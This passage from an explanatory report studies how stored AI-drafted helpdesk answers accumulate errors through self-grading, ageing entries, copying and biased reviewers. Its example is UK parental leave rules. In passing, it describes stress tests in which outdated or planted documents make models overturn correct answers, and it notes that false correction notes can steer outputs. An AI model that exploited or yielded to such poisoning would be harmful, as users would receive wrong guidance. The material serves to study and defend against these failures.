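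As with a second reviewer, grading the entries again helps only if the second grader makes different mistakes. A correct entry should get a grade of 1 and a wrong one a grade of 0. If the first grader gives a wrong entry 0.9 and the second gives it 0.8, their errors are 0.9 and 0.8, and the second grade confirms the mistake. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that a second grader can't correct the inflated grades if its errors only repeat the first grader's. In their tests, more capable models graded more accurately overall but still tended to overrate the same entries. Using models from other families or panels of several models didn't solve the problem either.

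A different kind of evidence, such as running a program or looking up the source, can help. On a test of turning ordinary questions into database queries, an agent without memory got 52.4% right and one that graded its own memory got 54.0%. A version that marked down entries with suspiciously high grades, without access to the right answers, reached 56.9%. Even self-graded memory improved accuracy overall on this test, so the need for better checking is not a reason to avoid storing answers.

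### Checking against original sources only

The safest gate for a helpdesk would check each draft against original sources only, even if the model used stored answers to write it. In the father's case, a sentence-by-sentence check would reject the false sentence because the GOV.UK section doesn't support it. None of these studies tested such a gate in a store that grows through reuse. Like any sentence-by-sentence check, it would also fail to catch a draft that left out the exception.

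The gate would also reject some good answers. Suppose the employer has agreed to let all parents take single days, and an officer adds this to a reply from her own knowledge. If the agreement is not in the staff handbook, the gate will find no support for it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports this kind of failure in agent memory, where the evidence for an entry may lie outside the sources attached to it. With more of the history, some checking models accepted some valid entries they had previously rejected, but rejection of unsupported entries remained inconsistent. A helpdesk should therefore send rejected drafts to an officer instead of discarding them. If she can confirm the agreement, she should add it to the handbook so that the gate can find it next time.

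The system should also alert an officer when a stored answer and an original source disagree. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, found that all the memory systems it reviewed could store and retrieve entries, but none fully supported handling conflicts between entries or checking them against evidence. Without such an alert, the model may receive both the GOV.UK exception and the old entry, and choose one without the officer knowing that they conflict.

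## How correct answers go out of date

The one-year service condition in the helpdesk's parental leave answer was correct when the officer approved it, but became false on 6 April 2026. A better model lowers the draft error rate and a more careful officer raises the catch rate, but neither prevents this kind of error. Even if every entry were right when approved, the share of wrong answers would rise over time unless somebody maintained the entries.

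### The half-life formula

The *half-life* (h) of a set of entries is the time after which half of them have gone out of date. If entries go out of date at a constant rate, the chance that an entry of age t is outdated is

1 − 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of four years, 16% of entries are outdated after one year, 29% after two, 50% after four and 75% after eight. Because the rate is constant, an entry still correct after three years is no more likely to become outdated next month than one approved yesterday.

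A helpdesk can estimate h from its own store. Staff take a sample of entries of about the same age, set aside those that were already wrong when approved, and check the rest against the original sources. If a share s is outdated, then

h = t / log₂(1 / (1 − s))

For example, if 50 of 200 one-year-old entries are outdated, s is 25% and the half-life is about 2.4 years.

A single half-life works badly for a store that mixes durable and short-lived answers. Suppose half of the entries have a half-life of six months and the other half have a half-life of ten years. After one year, 41% of the store is outdated. A single half-life fitted to that figure predicts 65% after two years, but the true share is 53%, because most of the entries still correct after the first year are durable ones. Estimating a separate half-life for each type of question avoids this error.

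The formula is even less suitable when one event invalidates many entries at once. Suppose 40 entries mention the one-year condition. They all became wrong on 6 April 2026. A half-life can describe the average effect of many such changes over the years, but it can't predict when the next one will come. If the government has announced a date, the helpdesk should use that instead.

### How quickly medical advice ages

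In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews in medicine, which combine the results of all the trials that can be found on a question. They looked for signs that a review needed updating because of newer evidence, such as a result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect that changed in size by at least half, or new information about harm. Half of the reviews had such a sign within 5.5 years. Reviews on heart and circulation topics developed these signs at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

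Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, assessed 17 US guidelines for doctors. They surveyed the experts who had written the guidelines and searched for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the evidence on one was inconclusive. The researchers estimated that half of such guidelines are outdated after 5.8 years. According to the agency's summary, *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), the heart failure guideline was obsolete enough to withdraw, but the pressure ulcer guideline still represented good care.

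Advice about a new disease goes out of date faster. NICE, which publishes guidance for the UK health service, kept its COVID-19 guidelines under continuous review. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations and found that half had been changed or withdrawn within 739 days. For drug recommendations, the figure was 335 days.

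With these half-lives, one can check how well a constant rate fits:

| Type of advice | Half-life | Age | Outdated, by the formula | Outdated, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 5.5 years | 1 year | 12% | 15% |
| Systematic reviews | 5.5 years | 2 years | 22% | 23% |
| US guidelines | 5.8 years | 3.6 years | 35% | 10% |
| COVID-19 recommendations | 739 days | 781 days | 52% | 75% |

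The formula fits the systematic reviews well. The US guidelines aged slowly at first and then much faster, perhaps because evidence has to build up before it overturns established advice. With only 17 guidelines, the curve is rough, but a constant rate would have made 10% of them outdated within 11 months instead of 3.6 years.

A quarter of the COVID-19 recommendations ended in the six-week period between day 739 and day 781. When NICE withdrew a whole guideline, McFarlane and colleagues counted every recommendation in it as ending that day, which probably explains why so many ended so close together. A change in the law would similarly make a group of helpdesk answers go out of date at the same time.

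These studies differ in what they measure. McFarlane and colleagues counted any update, including a repaired link or a clearer sentence, so some of the recommendations they counted as expired had never become wrong. Any estimate based on how often people edit a document has the same problem. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, a study of reviews from the medical network Cochrane, cites earlier findings that only 3% to 9% of updates changed a review's results and conclusions.

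### Obsolete answers on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is closer to an answer base. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched the comments under answers for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated", and found 52,177 answers that somebody appeared to have called obsolete. They checked a sample by hand and found that about 75% really were.

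For 58.4% of the answers, the comment came within 24 hours of posting. Most of these answers were probably obsolete from the start, because the person answering didn't know that the software had changed. In an answer base, some entries that seem to have gone out of date would likewise have been wrong when approved, and a reviewer who checked the current manual could have caught them.

Even after a public complaint, the authors or other users updated only 20.5% of a sample of 669 answers that were confirmed obsolete, after an average of 119 days. The original author pointed out the problem in only 24.3% of all cases, while people who had never taken part in the discussion did so in 38.2%. A programmer can often tell that an answer is obsolete because the code fails to run, but an employee who receives an outdated answer about leave gets no such warning.

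Zhang and colleagues also studied answers that mentioned RFCs, the numbered documents that contain Internet standards. By May 2018, newer RFCs had replaced about 14% of all RFCs, but half of the 21,591 answers referred to one that had been replaced. This is probably because people cite a few important standards, such as those for web traffic, far more than the rest, and those standards get revised, so one revision can affect many answers. Only 611 of the 10,793 affected answers (5.7%) had been updated to match.

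The study doesn't show how quickly programming answers become obsolete, because it covers only answers that somebody complained about, and nobody knows how many others were obsolete. It also counts answers as obsolete even if they still worked for people with older software, as 63.8% of them did. Some old helpdesk answers also remain useful, since an employee disputing a refusal from 2025 may need the rule that applied then. Adding the dates when an old answer applied would keep it usable, whereas deleting it would lose that information.

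### Why page changes overstate answer changes

It takes years to observe how medical advice ages, but a computer can check web pages every hour. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) used such checks to estimate half-lives when developing FreshCache, a semantic cache for systems that answer from the web. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, they collected 8,072 questions in five classes and fetched the top web pages for each. They fetched the pages again after about 1, 12 and 24 hours and after seven days, and counted a page as changed if its main text differed at all.

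They then asked an AI judge whether each of 396 changes seen after 24 hours would make the saved answer wrong:

| Class of question | Examples | Half-life of pages | Changes that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | History, definitions | 22 days | 4.5% |
| Slow | Company and policy facts | 16 days | 20.8% |
| Medium | Financial and other news | 15 hours | 20.2% |
| Fast | Live scores, prices | 3 hours | 33.3% |
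| Real-time | Traffic, weather | 30 seconds (assumed) | 67.0% |

Definitions don't go out of date every three weeks. Web pages also change when a banner rotates or a view counter goes up, and only 34.3% of the 396 changes affected the answer. That share may be too high, because a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, judged the changes. In a second test, the researchers compared answers written from the old and new versions of the pages for 250 questions, and 17.2% of the page changes led to a wrong answer.

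If pages change at a constant rate and a fixed share of the changes matters, an answer's half-life is roughly the page's half-life divided by that share. For policy facts, 16 days divided by 0.208 gives about 11 weeks. For timeless facts, the result is about 16 months, which is still implausibly short. That estimate is based on 22 changes, only one of which mattered, and on pages observed for only a week. A helpdesk shouldn't use these figures for its own answers.

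FreshCache reuses a saved answer only if the estimated chance that it is stale is at most 10%. As a safety margin, the formula uses an ageing rate for answers that is 1.5 times the rate for pages. An answer can therefore be reused for about a tenth of the page half-life, which is 18 minutes for a price and a day and a half for a policy fact. For older answers, the system can keep the list of relevant pages, fetch them again where necessary and write a new answer.

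In a simulation with pages fetched 24 hours apart, this rule avoided 98% of web searches, and 3.3% of reuses involved a page that had changed. The rate of such reuses was 14.9% for a cache with a fixed expiry time for each class. It was 0.1% for a second version of FreshCache, which replaced the formula with a small neural network that also used the website and the kind of answer as inputs.

That network did far worse on questions from elsewhere. On EvolvingQA, a test based on facts that change in Wikipedia, it reused answers for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of those answers were out of date. The correct answer had changed for only 23% of the questions in the test, so reusing answers at random would probably have done better. Mansoor and colleagues explain that the network had learned how often certain websites change, which didn't help it predict when a particular fact would change.

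On DailyQA, which covers sport, finance and current events, the network reused almost no answers. The simpler half-life formula reused answers for 25.1% of questions, but 16.3% of those answers were wrong because they were out of date, well above the 10% limit. An organisation therefore needs to test half-lives on its own questions before relying on them.

### What outdated passages do to new answers

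A model that receives an outdated entry alongside a newer passage might notice the newer one and use that instead. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, tested this with questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Each model received the current passage and two others that were on a similar topic but didn't contain the answer. The researchers then added the outdated version of the current passage:

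| Model | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with it | Wrong, without it | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the models expressed uncertainty. The outdated passage made wrong answers three to five times as common, even though the models had the current date, the date of each passage, and instructions to prefer the latest information.

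Changing the order of the passages didn't reliably help. Llama 3.1 70B did best with the newest passage first (88.0% correct). Qwen 2.5 7B did worst with that order, at 40.8%, and got 61.7% with the oldest first.

Ouyang and colleagues found that penalising older documents during the search also had a drawback, because the system found current documents less often. Without the penalty, an outdated document appeared in the top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. The penalty reduced these figures to 50% and 70%.

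These three models are now old, but newer ones can also follow outdated text. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice had reversed. They gave each model one document containing the old advice. GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without the document. This stress test doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 would fail if it also saw the current advice. It is closer to a case where a stored answer has pushed the official guidance out of the search results.

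Instructions to rely on the outdated document increased errors. With a neutral prompt, the document overturned 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Many retrieval systems use such instructions to stop the model from making things up, and GOV.UK Chat instructs its model to answer only from the retrieved sections. The rule is sensible when every source is current, but it also makes a model less likely to correct an outdated entry using information from its training.

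Telling the models when advice had stopped applying worked much better than giving them dates alone. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question, from when the advice was valid to when it no longer was. This had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also gave the end date of the advice, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. On the parental leave entry, "the one-year condition applies until 5 April 2026" should therefore work better than "approved in April 2025", though somebody still has to learn about the change and add the end date.

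Adding a correction beside the old text may also fail. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions that required combining two facts. The model used realistically worded corrections only about a third of the time. When a correction named the question it applied to, the model used it more than 90% of the time. However, it accepted false corrections worded this way almost as often, so anyone who can add such notes has a lot of influence over the answers.

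### How a rewritten answer looks current

In July 2026, a man four months into his job asks whether he can take unpaid parental leave. The retriever finds the April 2025 entry, and the model drafts a reply: "Not yet. You need to have worked here for more than a year." A benefits officer remembers the old rule and approves the draft. The system saves the reply with the date 14 July 2026.

The helpdesk now has a new entry that repeats a rule nobody has checked for 15 months. If the half-life is two years, the formula gives the original entry a 35% chance of being outdated and the new one a 0% chance, because the new entry is zero days old. Every further rewrite would reset the age to zero again.

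The new entry was already wrong when the officer approved it, so it isn't strictly outdated. She could have caught the mistake by opening the GOV.UK page. But an audit of only old entries will miss it, and so will a rule that deletes entries after a year.

The new date can also help the mistake spread. Ahmed and colleagues tested a method that ranks recent documents higher and checks for signs that newer advice has replaced a document. It reduced the rate at which outdated documents overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but only when the dates were reliable. Suppose the helpdesk's copy of the GOV.UK page has the date of the April 2026 change. The saved reply is dated July, so ranking by date will place the mistaken reply above the guidance that contradicts it.

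Such dates directly mislead some models. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. Each version came with the date of its text and a separate *collection date*, the day someone had supposedly downloaded it. Downloading an old version today doesn't make its contents newer, so a careful reader would ignore the collection date and use the version with the newer text.

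The researchers gave one version a collection date that matched the date in the question and the other a date one day later, then swapped the two dates and changed nothing else. Five open-weight models were 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the matching date. Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. In a follow-up on 128 other pages, telling the models not to choose by collection date barely reduced the effect.

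The effect was much smaller when both collection dates were far from the date in the question. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages. A helpdesk that uses one of the strongest current models is therefore less likely to have this problem when the model reads the passages. But a better model can't correct the error if the search ranks by the wrong date and leaves the guidance out.

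The provenance record can prevent the false date if it separately records when the system saved the wording and when somebody last checked the content against an original source. A new answer should inherit the earliest check date among the stored entries it draws on, unless the officer rechecks the content. The July reply would then have a check date of April 2025, which the helpdesk could use to decide when to review the entry again.

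The evidence in a medical review can also be older than the publication date suggests. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found a median of eight months between the last search for evidence and publication. In the study by Shojania and colleagues, 7% of reviews already needed an update when they were published.

Inherited dates will make some good answers look older than they are. A reply that takes only a greeting or a phone number from an old entry still gets that entry's date, and an officer may spend a few minutes confirming that the reply is correct. This is usually a minor problem compared with a false rule that looks newer than the law.

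## When errors accumulate and when they level off

An answer base gets worse when officers approve wrong drafts, the model copies wrong entries into new drafts, and correct entries go out of date. It improves when new correct entries dilute the wrong ones and staff repair some of the wrong ones. The illustrative formula below combines all five effects, but nobody has fitted it to a real answer base.

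### A formula for the share of bad entries

Call an entry bad if it is wrong today, whether it was wrong when approved or has gone out of date since. Let x be the share of entries that are bad. Three yearly rates matter, along with the draft error rate (e), the catch rate (d) and the copying rate (a):

- The growth rate, g, is the number of new entries per year as a share of the store. At g = 0.5, a store of 1,000 entries gains about ten a week.
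- The ageing rate, λ (lambda), is the rate at which correct entries go out of date. It equals 0.69 divided by the half-life, so λ = 0.1 means a half-life of about seven years.
- The repair rate, m, is the rate at which staff correct bad entries. At m = 0.5, a bad entry waits two years on average.

Suppose each new draft draws on one stored entry, which has probability x of being bad. A bad entry raises the chance that the draft is wrong from e to e + a, so on average a share e + a·x of drafts are wrong. Reviewers miss a share 1 − d of those, so the bad share of new entries is (1 − d)(e + a·x).

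New entries raise x if they are worse than the existing store and lower it if they are better. Ageing turns some of the correct entries bad, and repair turns some of the bad ones correct. The yearly change in x is therefore

dx/dt = g[(1 − d)(e + a·x) − x] + λ(1 − x) − m·x

In an example with e = 5%, d = 60%, a = 0.8, g = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and no repair, when 10% of the store is bad, about 5% of new entries are bad. Adding new entries lowers x by 2.4 percentage points a year, but ageing raises it by 9 points, so the store gets worse. When 25% of the store is bad, 10% of new entries are bad. Adding new entries then lowers x by 7.5 points a year and ageing raises it by the same amount, so x stops changing.

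Setting the yearly change to zero and solving for x gives this level directly:

x* = [g(1 − d)e + λ] / [g(1 − (1 − d)a) + λ + m]

With the same numbers, x* is 0.11 / 0.44, or 25%. One entry in four ends up bad, even though when the model works from correct sources, it gets only 5% of drafts wrong and reviewers catch most of those.

The share of bad entries takes years to level off. A store that starts with 2% bad entries has 10% after one year, 15% after two and 22% after five. A good audit result in the first few months is therefore weak evidence about the level the store will eventually reach.

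### Copying has a limit, but ageing doesn't

Changing one thing at a time shows what matters most:

| Case | Bad entries in the long run |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 25% |
| Nothing goes out of date | 2.9% |
| The model never copies errors | 18% |
| The model makes no errors of its own | 23% |
| Reviewers catch 90% of wrong drafts | 18% |
| Reviewers catch every wrong draft | 17% |
| Staff repair bad entries at a rate of 0.5 | 12% |
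| Reviewers catch only 20% of copied errors, but still 60% of new ones | 39% |
| Growth slows from 0.5 to 0.1 | 61% |
| Growth stops, with no repair | 100% |

If no entries go out of date, copying adds only a limited number of errors. Reviewers let new errors into 2% of entries. Copying reproduces 32% of those (0.4 × 0.8), then 32% of the copies, and so on. The total is 2% + 0.64% + 0.20% + ..., or about 2.9%, which is roughly 1.5 times the original 2%. If reviewers catch only 20% of copied errors, the factor is 2.8. The factor stays finite as long as the model fails to copy some errors or reviewers catch some of the copies.

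Ageing is different because it affects entries that are already in the store. Even a perfect reviewer leaves 17% of the store bad. If growth and repair both stop, about a tenth of the remaining correct entries go out of date each year, and x approaches 100%.

Rapid growth can hide this problem. A new helpdesk adds many entries, most of them correct, which keeps down the share of bad entries. Once staff have covered the common questions, growth slows and the same ageing rate raises that share much more. At a growth rate of 0.1, the long-run share of bad entries is 61%, even though drafting and review are as good as before.

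Repair limits the share of bad entries whether or not the store is growing. With no growth and a repair rate of 0.5, the share settles at 17%. To hold the share at 5% in the starting case, staff would need to correct the average bad entry within about seven months.

The number of bad entries can rise even when their share of the store is steady. If that share stays at 25%, their number grows in proportion to the store.

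### Which assumptions change the result

The copying rate of 0.8 is fairly high, but lowering it makes less difference than one might expect. For *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) built a store of 182,546 documents from exam questions and deliberately corrupted most of them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of the questions correctly without documents, 98.6% with correct documents and 27% with factually corrupted ones. The gap between the last two figures corresponds to a copying rate of about 0.72. Across the five models tested, false documents overturned 25% to 72% of the answers that the models got right with correct documents.

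Copying rates of 0.25 and 0.72 give long-run shares of bad entries of 20% and 24%, close to the original 25%, because ageing accounts for most of them. The copying rate matters more if reviewers catch only 20% of copied errors, in which case the share ranges from 22% to 35%.

Those tests used multiple-choice questions with documents that stated an answer outright, so the rates may differ at a helpdesk. The copying rate can be much lower when the model also sees an original source. In that situation, the rate in *MemDoctor* was roughly 0.1, and a rate of 0.1 gives a long-run share of 19%.

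The formula also assumes that the system retrieves bad entries in proportion to their number, but search doesn't work that way. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, AI articles took more than their share of the top results. That result concerns AI authorship rather than errors, so bad entries could be retrieved more or less often than good ones. If the system uses a bad entry twice as often as a good one, the long-run share rises from 25% to 31%. If it uses bad entries half as often, perhaps because they concern old policies that few people ask about, the share falls to 22%.

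The conclusion about copying would be weaker if the system strongly favoured bad entries. If nothing goes out of date but the system uses bad entries four times as often as good ones, the long-run share of bad entries is 16% instead of 2.9%. The system could favour bad entries if wrong answers are short and direct while correct ones include several conditions.

An average also doesn't show where the bad entries are. If 25% of the store is bad, every entry on parental leave could be wrong while most other topics are fine. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that in their own tests, accuracy on a mixture of clean and corrupted documents was a poor guide to the worst case. The share of bad entries will also jump when a change in the law invalidates many entries at once.

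Finally, the formula assumes that reviewers never turn a correct draft into a wrong one. Suppose an officer remembers the old one-year condition and adds it to drafts that rightly leave it out. If reviewers spoil 5% of correct drafts, the long-run share of wrong answers rises from 25% to 29%. Without ageing, it rises from 2.9% to 9.4%, so false corrections would do more harm than copying.

### Replacing data and adding to it

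Researchers studying model collapse have examined a similar loop for longer, although in theirs the model itself changes. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

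One cause is that a limited sample can miss rare cases. Druck and Smith give the example of someone who rolls a die ten times without getting a 2, then reweights the die to match those rolls, so it will never land on 2 again. Shumailov and colleagues identify two other causes. A model may be unable to represent the data accurately, and the training method may fail to find the best version of the model.

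They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When later models were trained without any of the original text, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28, meaning the models predicted it less well. When each round included 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

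In that experiment, each new dataset replaced most or all of the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the internet accumulates instead. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew from round to round when model-written stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to it. When data accumulated, models that generate the shapes of molecules also held steady, but models that generate faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

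Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round generates new data from the latest fit and adds fresh noise. If new data replaces old, the noise from every round counts in full, so after n rounds the error is n times the original error. If data accumulates, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the dataset. Its contribution to the squared error is 1/i², and the total is

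1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Having more data isn't enough by itself. If each round discards the original data but generates a larger artificial dataset, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows slowly but without limit. The formulas give these errors, as multiples of the error in the first round:

| Rounds | Replace all data | Replace with a growing artificial dataset | Keep everything |
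|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Artificial data can still do harm when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulating artificial data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Researchers use "model collapse" to mean several things, including error that grows without limit and the loss of all but a few kinds of output. A method that prevents one may not prevent another.

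The limit of 1.64 does not apply to an answer base. Regression averages over the whole dataset, so random errors partly cancel out. A language model that uses an answer base reads only a few passages, and if three of them contain the same false rule about parental leave, the errors do not cancel out. Druck and Smith suggest that collapse could be more dramatic with retrieval than with retraining because each answer rests on a small number of documents.

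The advantage of keeping original sources partly carries over. In a hypothetical store with no review and no ageing, the model gets 5% of drafts wrong by itself and copies every wrong entry it retrieves. If each round of answers replaces the last, 40% of the answers are wrong after ten rounds and 99% after a hundred. If the store keeps its correct originals and adds an equally large batch of answers each round, 10% of the store is wrong after ten rounds and 19% after a hundred.

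Keeping the original sources when adding AI answers to the store greatly slows the spread of errors, but the share of errors keeps rising as the originals become a smaller part of the store. Ranking original sources higher or reserving places for them could prevent that.

### What happens when the reviewer is biased

Neither of those model-collapse experiments included a reviewer. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added one, called a verifier. The verifier, a person or another model, accepts or rejects each piece of artificial data before the next round of training.

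Their theory also uses linear regression. The model tries to estimate an unknown true value, and the verifier has its own idea of that value, called its *knowledge center*. It accepts data close enough to what its own idea predicts. Yi and colleagues prove that, in a suitably designed process with ever more accepted data, each round brings the model closer to the verifier's knowledge center. The long-run result depends on how far that center is from the truth:

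- With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth.
- With a slightly biased verifier, it improves at first, because filtering removes random errors, but later levels off or gets worse.
- With a strongly biased verifier, it ends up worse than it began.

A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not where it ends up.

Experiments with more complicated models had broadly similar results. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own best images, chosen by a verifier. The best result scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, quality stopped improving early or declined. On news summaries, a small language model improved over the first several rounds and then levelled off. The verifier in that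 test compared the summaries with human-written ones, which a helpdesk won't have for new questions.

The theory concerns retraining, but a reviewer can select stored answers in a similar way. Suppose a benefits officer mistakenly believes that every parent must take leave in whole weeks. She approves drafts that agree with her and rewrites drafts that mention the exception for disabled children. Later drafts draw on those entries, so the stored answers increasingly reflect her belief. This would happen faster if she applied her belief more strictly. If she had to check each draft against the GOV.UK page, she could discover her mistake.

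The review article *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training loops in general. It finds that they pass on bias as efficiently as ability, and that the best a loop can achieve depends on the quality of its checks. Running code and checking proofs work best, model judges are weaker, and a model's confidence in its own answers is the weakest check.

### Why the reviewer's own figures may look fine

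A reviewer's blind spots also affect the figures an organisation uses to monitor quality. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied systems in which a cheap model answers each question and a second model checks the answer. If the checker rejects the answer, a stronger model writes a new one, and the cheap model then trains on these replacements.

Such a loop learns only from errors that the checker catches, so Rajput and colleagues predict that the error rate among delivered answers will level off instead of reaching zero. They expect it to settle at roughly the share of answers that were wrong and that the checker missed at the start. In this report's notation, that share is e × (1 − d), the same expression as the share of wrong answers that first enter an answer base.

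In a simulation testing this prediction, 43.8% of answers were initially wrong and the checker missed 76.4% of the errors, so the predicted error rate was 33.4%. The actual rate levelled off at 25% because training on the caught errors also corrected some of the missed ones. When training also included the answers that the checker had accepted, the rate levelled off at 30%. That version is closer to write-back, since accepted mistakes become examples for later answers.

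With real language models, training on the replacements made the cheap model worse. In one run on school mathematics problems, the true error rate among delivered answers varied between 14% and 32%, while the checker's estimate stayed at about 3% because it can't include errors that the checker accepts. The exact path could differ in another run, but the gap between the true and estimated rates is too large to be due to chance.

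The same thing could happen with an answer base, even though the model's weights don't change. Suppose officers catch 60% of new errors but none of the copied ones. In the starting case, the correction rate stays at 3% of drafts (0.6 × 5%) every year while the share of bad entries rises to 55%.

Errors from a better drafting model can be harder to catch. Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, used as a checker, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The larger model's mistakes were more convincing. A better model also makes fewer mistakes, so it can still be worthwhile even when the checker catches a smaller share of them.

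Stronger checkers cut the share of missed errors on harder mathematics problems from 42% to between 5% and 9%. But one of them, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected some correct ones. In the simulation, four checkers with separate blind spots lowered the long-run error rate from 25% to 14%. Auditing a random 40% of items against the right answers lowered it only to 22%, because many of those items were ones the checker could already judge.

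### Models closer to retrieval

*Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) models a loop that includes search and user judgement. Its *RGB model* is named after the colours that represent competing answers to a new question, with red for a bad answer and green and blue for two good ones. Copies of each answer move between the web, a search engine, a training set and a language model, and each copy eventually expires.

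People filter answers from search engines and AI systems before adding them back to the web. The chance that an answer of quality q passes is proportional to q + C, where C measures how careless the filter is. Garetto and colleagues give the red answer a quality of 0.1 and the blue one 0.5. The blue answer is then three times as likely to pass when C = 0.1 (0.6 against 0.2), but only about 1.4 times as likely when C = 1 (1.5 against 1.1).

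One study compared three scenarios. The first had no AI answers. In the second, people reused search results ten times as often as AI answers and filtered both carefully. In the third, AI answers dominated and people filtered them carelessly. The second scenario produced fewer bad reused answers than the first, but the third produced about ten times as many as either. The third scenario also differed in several other settings, so careless filtering may account for only part of the increase.

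In both AI scenarios, 60% to 70% of the language model's information about the topic had previously passed through its own answers. Bad answers could therefore be rare even when most of the material was recycled, if people filtered well. Blending two sources into one answer, as language models often do, roughly doubled the share of bad answers in the third scenario.

Chance matters most when a topic is new. In some simulated runs, bad answers happened to spread first and outnumbered good ones for a while. A system that withheld answers until it had more information reduced this risk, but left more questions unanswered. Data from Stack Overflow suggests that good answers can take time to gain recognition. For 10% of questions, the community took more than a year to rank the best answer first. A helpdesk might therefore avoid storing answers about a new policy in its first weeks, when staff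 are still working out what it means.

Garetto and colleagues stress that their numbers aren't meaningful in absolute terms, because nobody knows the true values of most settings. The RGB model also assumes that old answers disappear and that good answers never become bad, which makes it easier for errors to level off at a low share. The model is a better description of a store that deletes old entries than of one that keeps serving them.

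Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, used real language models whose weights stayed fixed. They began with a collection of 20 posts about cryptocurrency and three small models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. In each round, every model read a random half of the collection and added one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. After 60 rounds, about 90% of the collection was AI-written.

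The models' answers became much more alike, with a measure of the distance between their average answers falling from about 20 to 5. At first, the Meta model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, while the DeepSeek model's answer was about large companies adopting cryptocurrency. By the end, all three produced nearly the same sentence about growing adoption, regulation, volatility and security. The researchers also proved, using some approximations, that a simplified statistical version of the system converges.

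A shared store of answers can make models' answers converge, even when the models come from different companies. If several models read from and write to the same store, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The experiment used one question, had no human review, and selected material at random instead of searching for relevant passages. It measured similarity, not accuracy, and the researchers call the convergence neither good nor bad in itself.

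## Why correcting one entry does not correct its copies

In September 2026, a benefits officer checks the April 2025 entry on parental leave against the GOV.UK page, sees that it leaves out two exceptions and corrects it. By then, four later answers in the answer base rest on the old version:

| Later answer | Drew on | Found by searching for "whole weeks"? |
|---|---|---|
| A general reply: "You must take the leave in whole weeks." | April 2025 entry | Yes |
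| A note for managers: "Turn down requests that aren't in whole weeks." | April 2025 entry | Yes |
| The reply to the father: "No, you have to take a full week, even for a single appointment." | April 2025 entry | No |
| A reply to a mother who asked what leave she could use for her disabled son's monthly hospital visit: "You can use annual leave or ask for flexible hours." | The father's reply | No |

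A similarity search would probably find the father's reply, because it means almost the same as the old rule. The mother's reply is much harder to find because it contains no false sentence, and the only sign of the error is that parental leave is missing from the list. Deleting the April 2025 entry wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that deleting a stored rule does not revise past work that followed it.

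### Following the links forward

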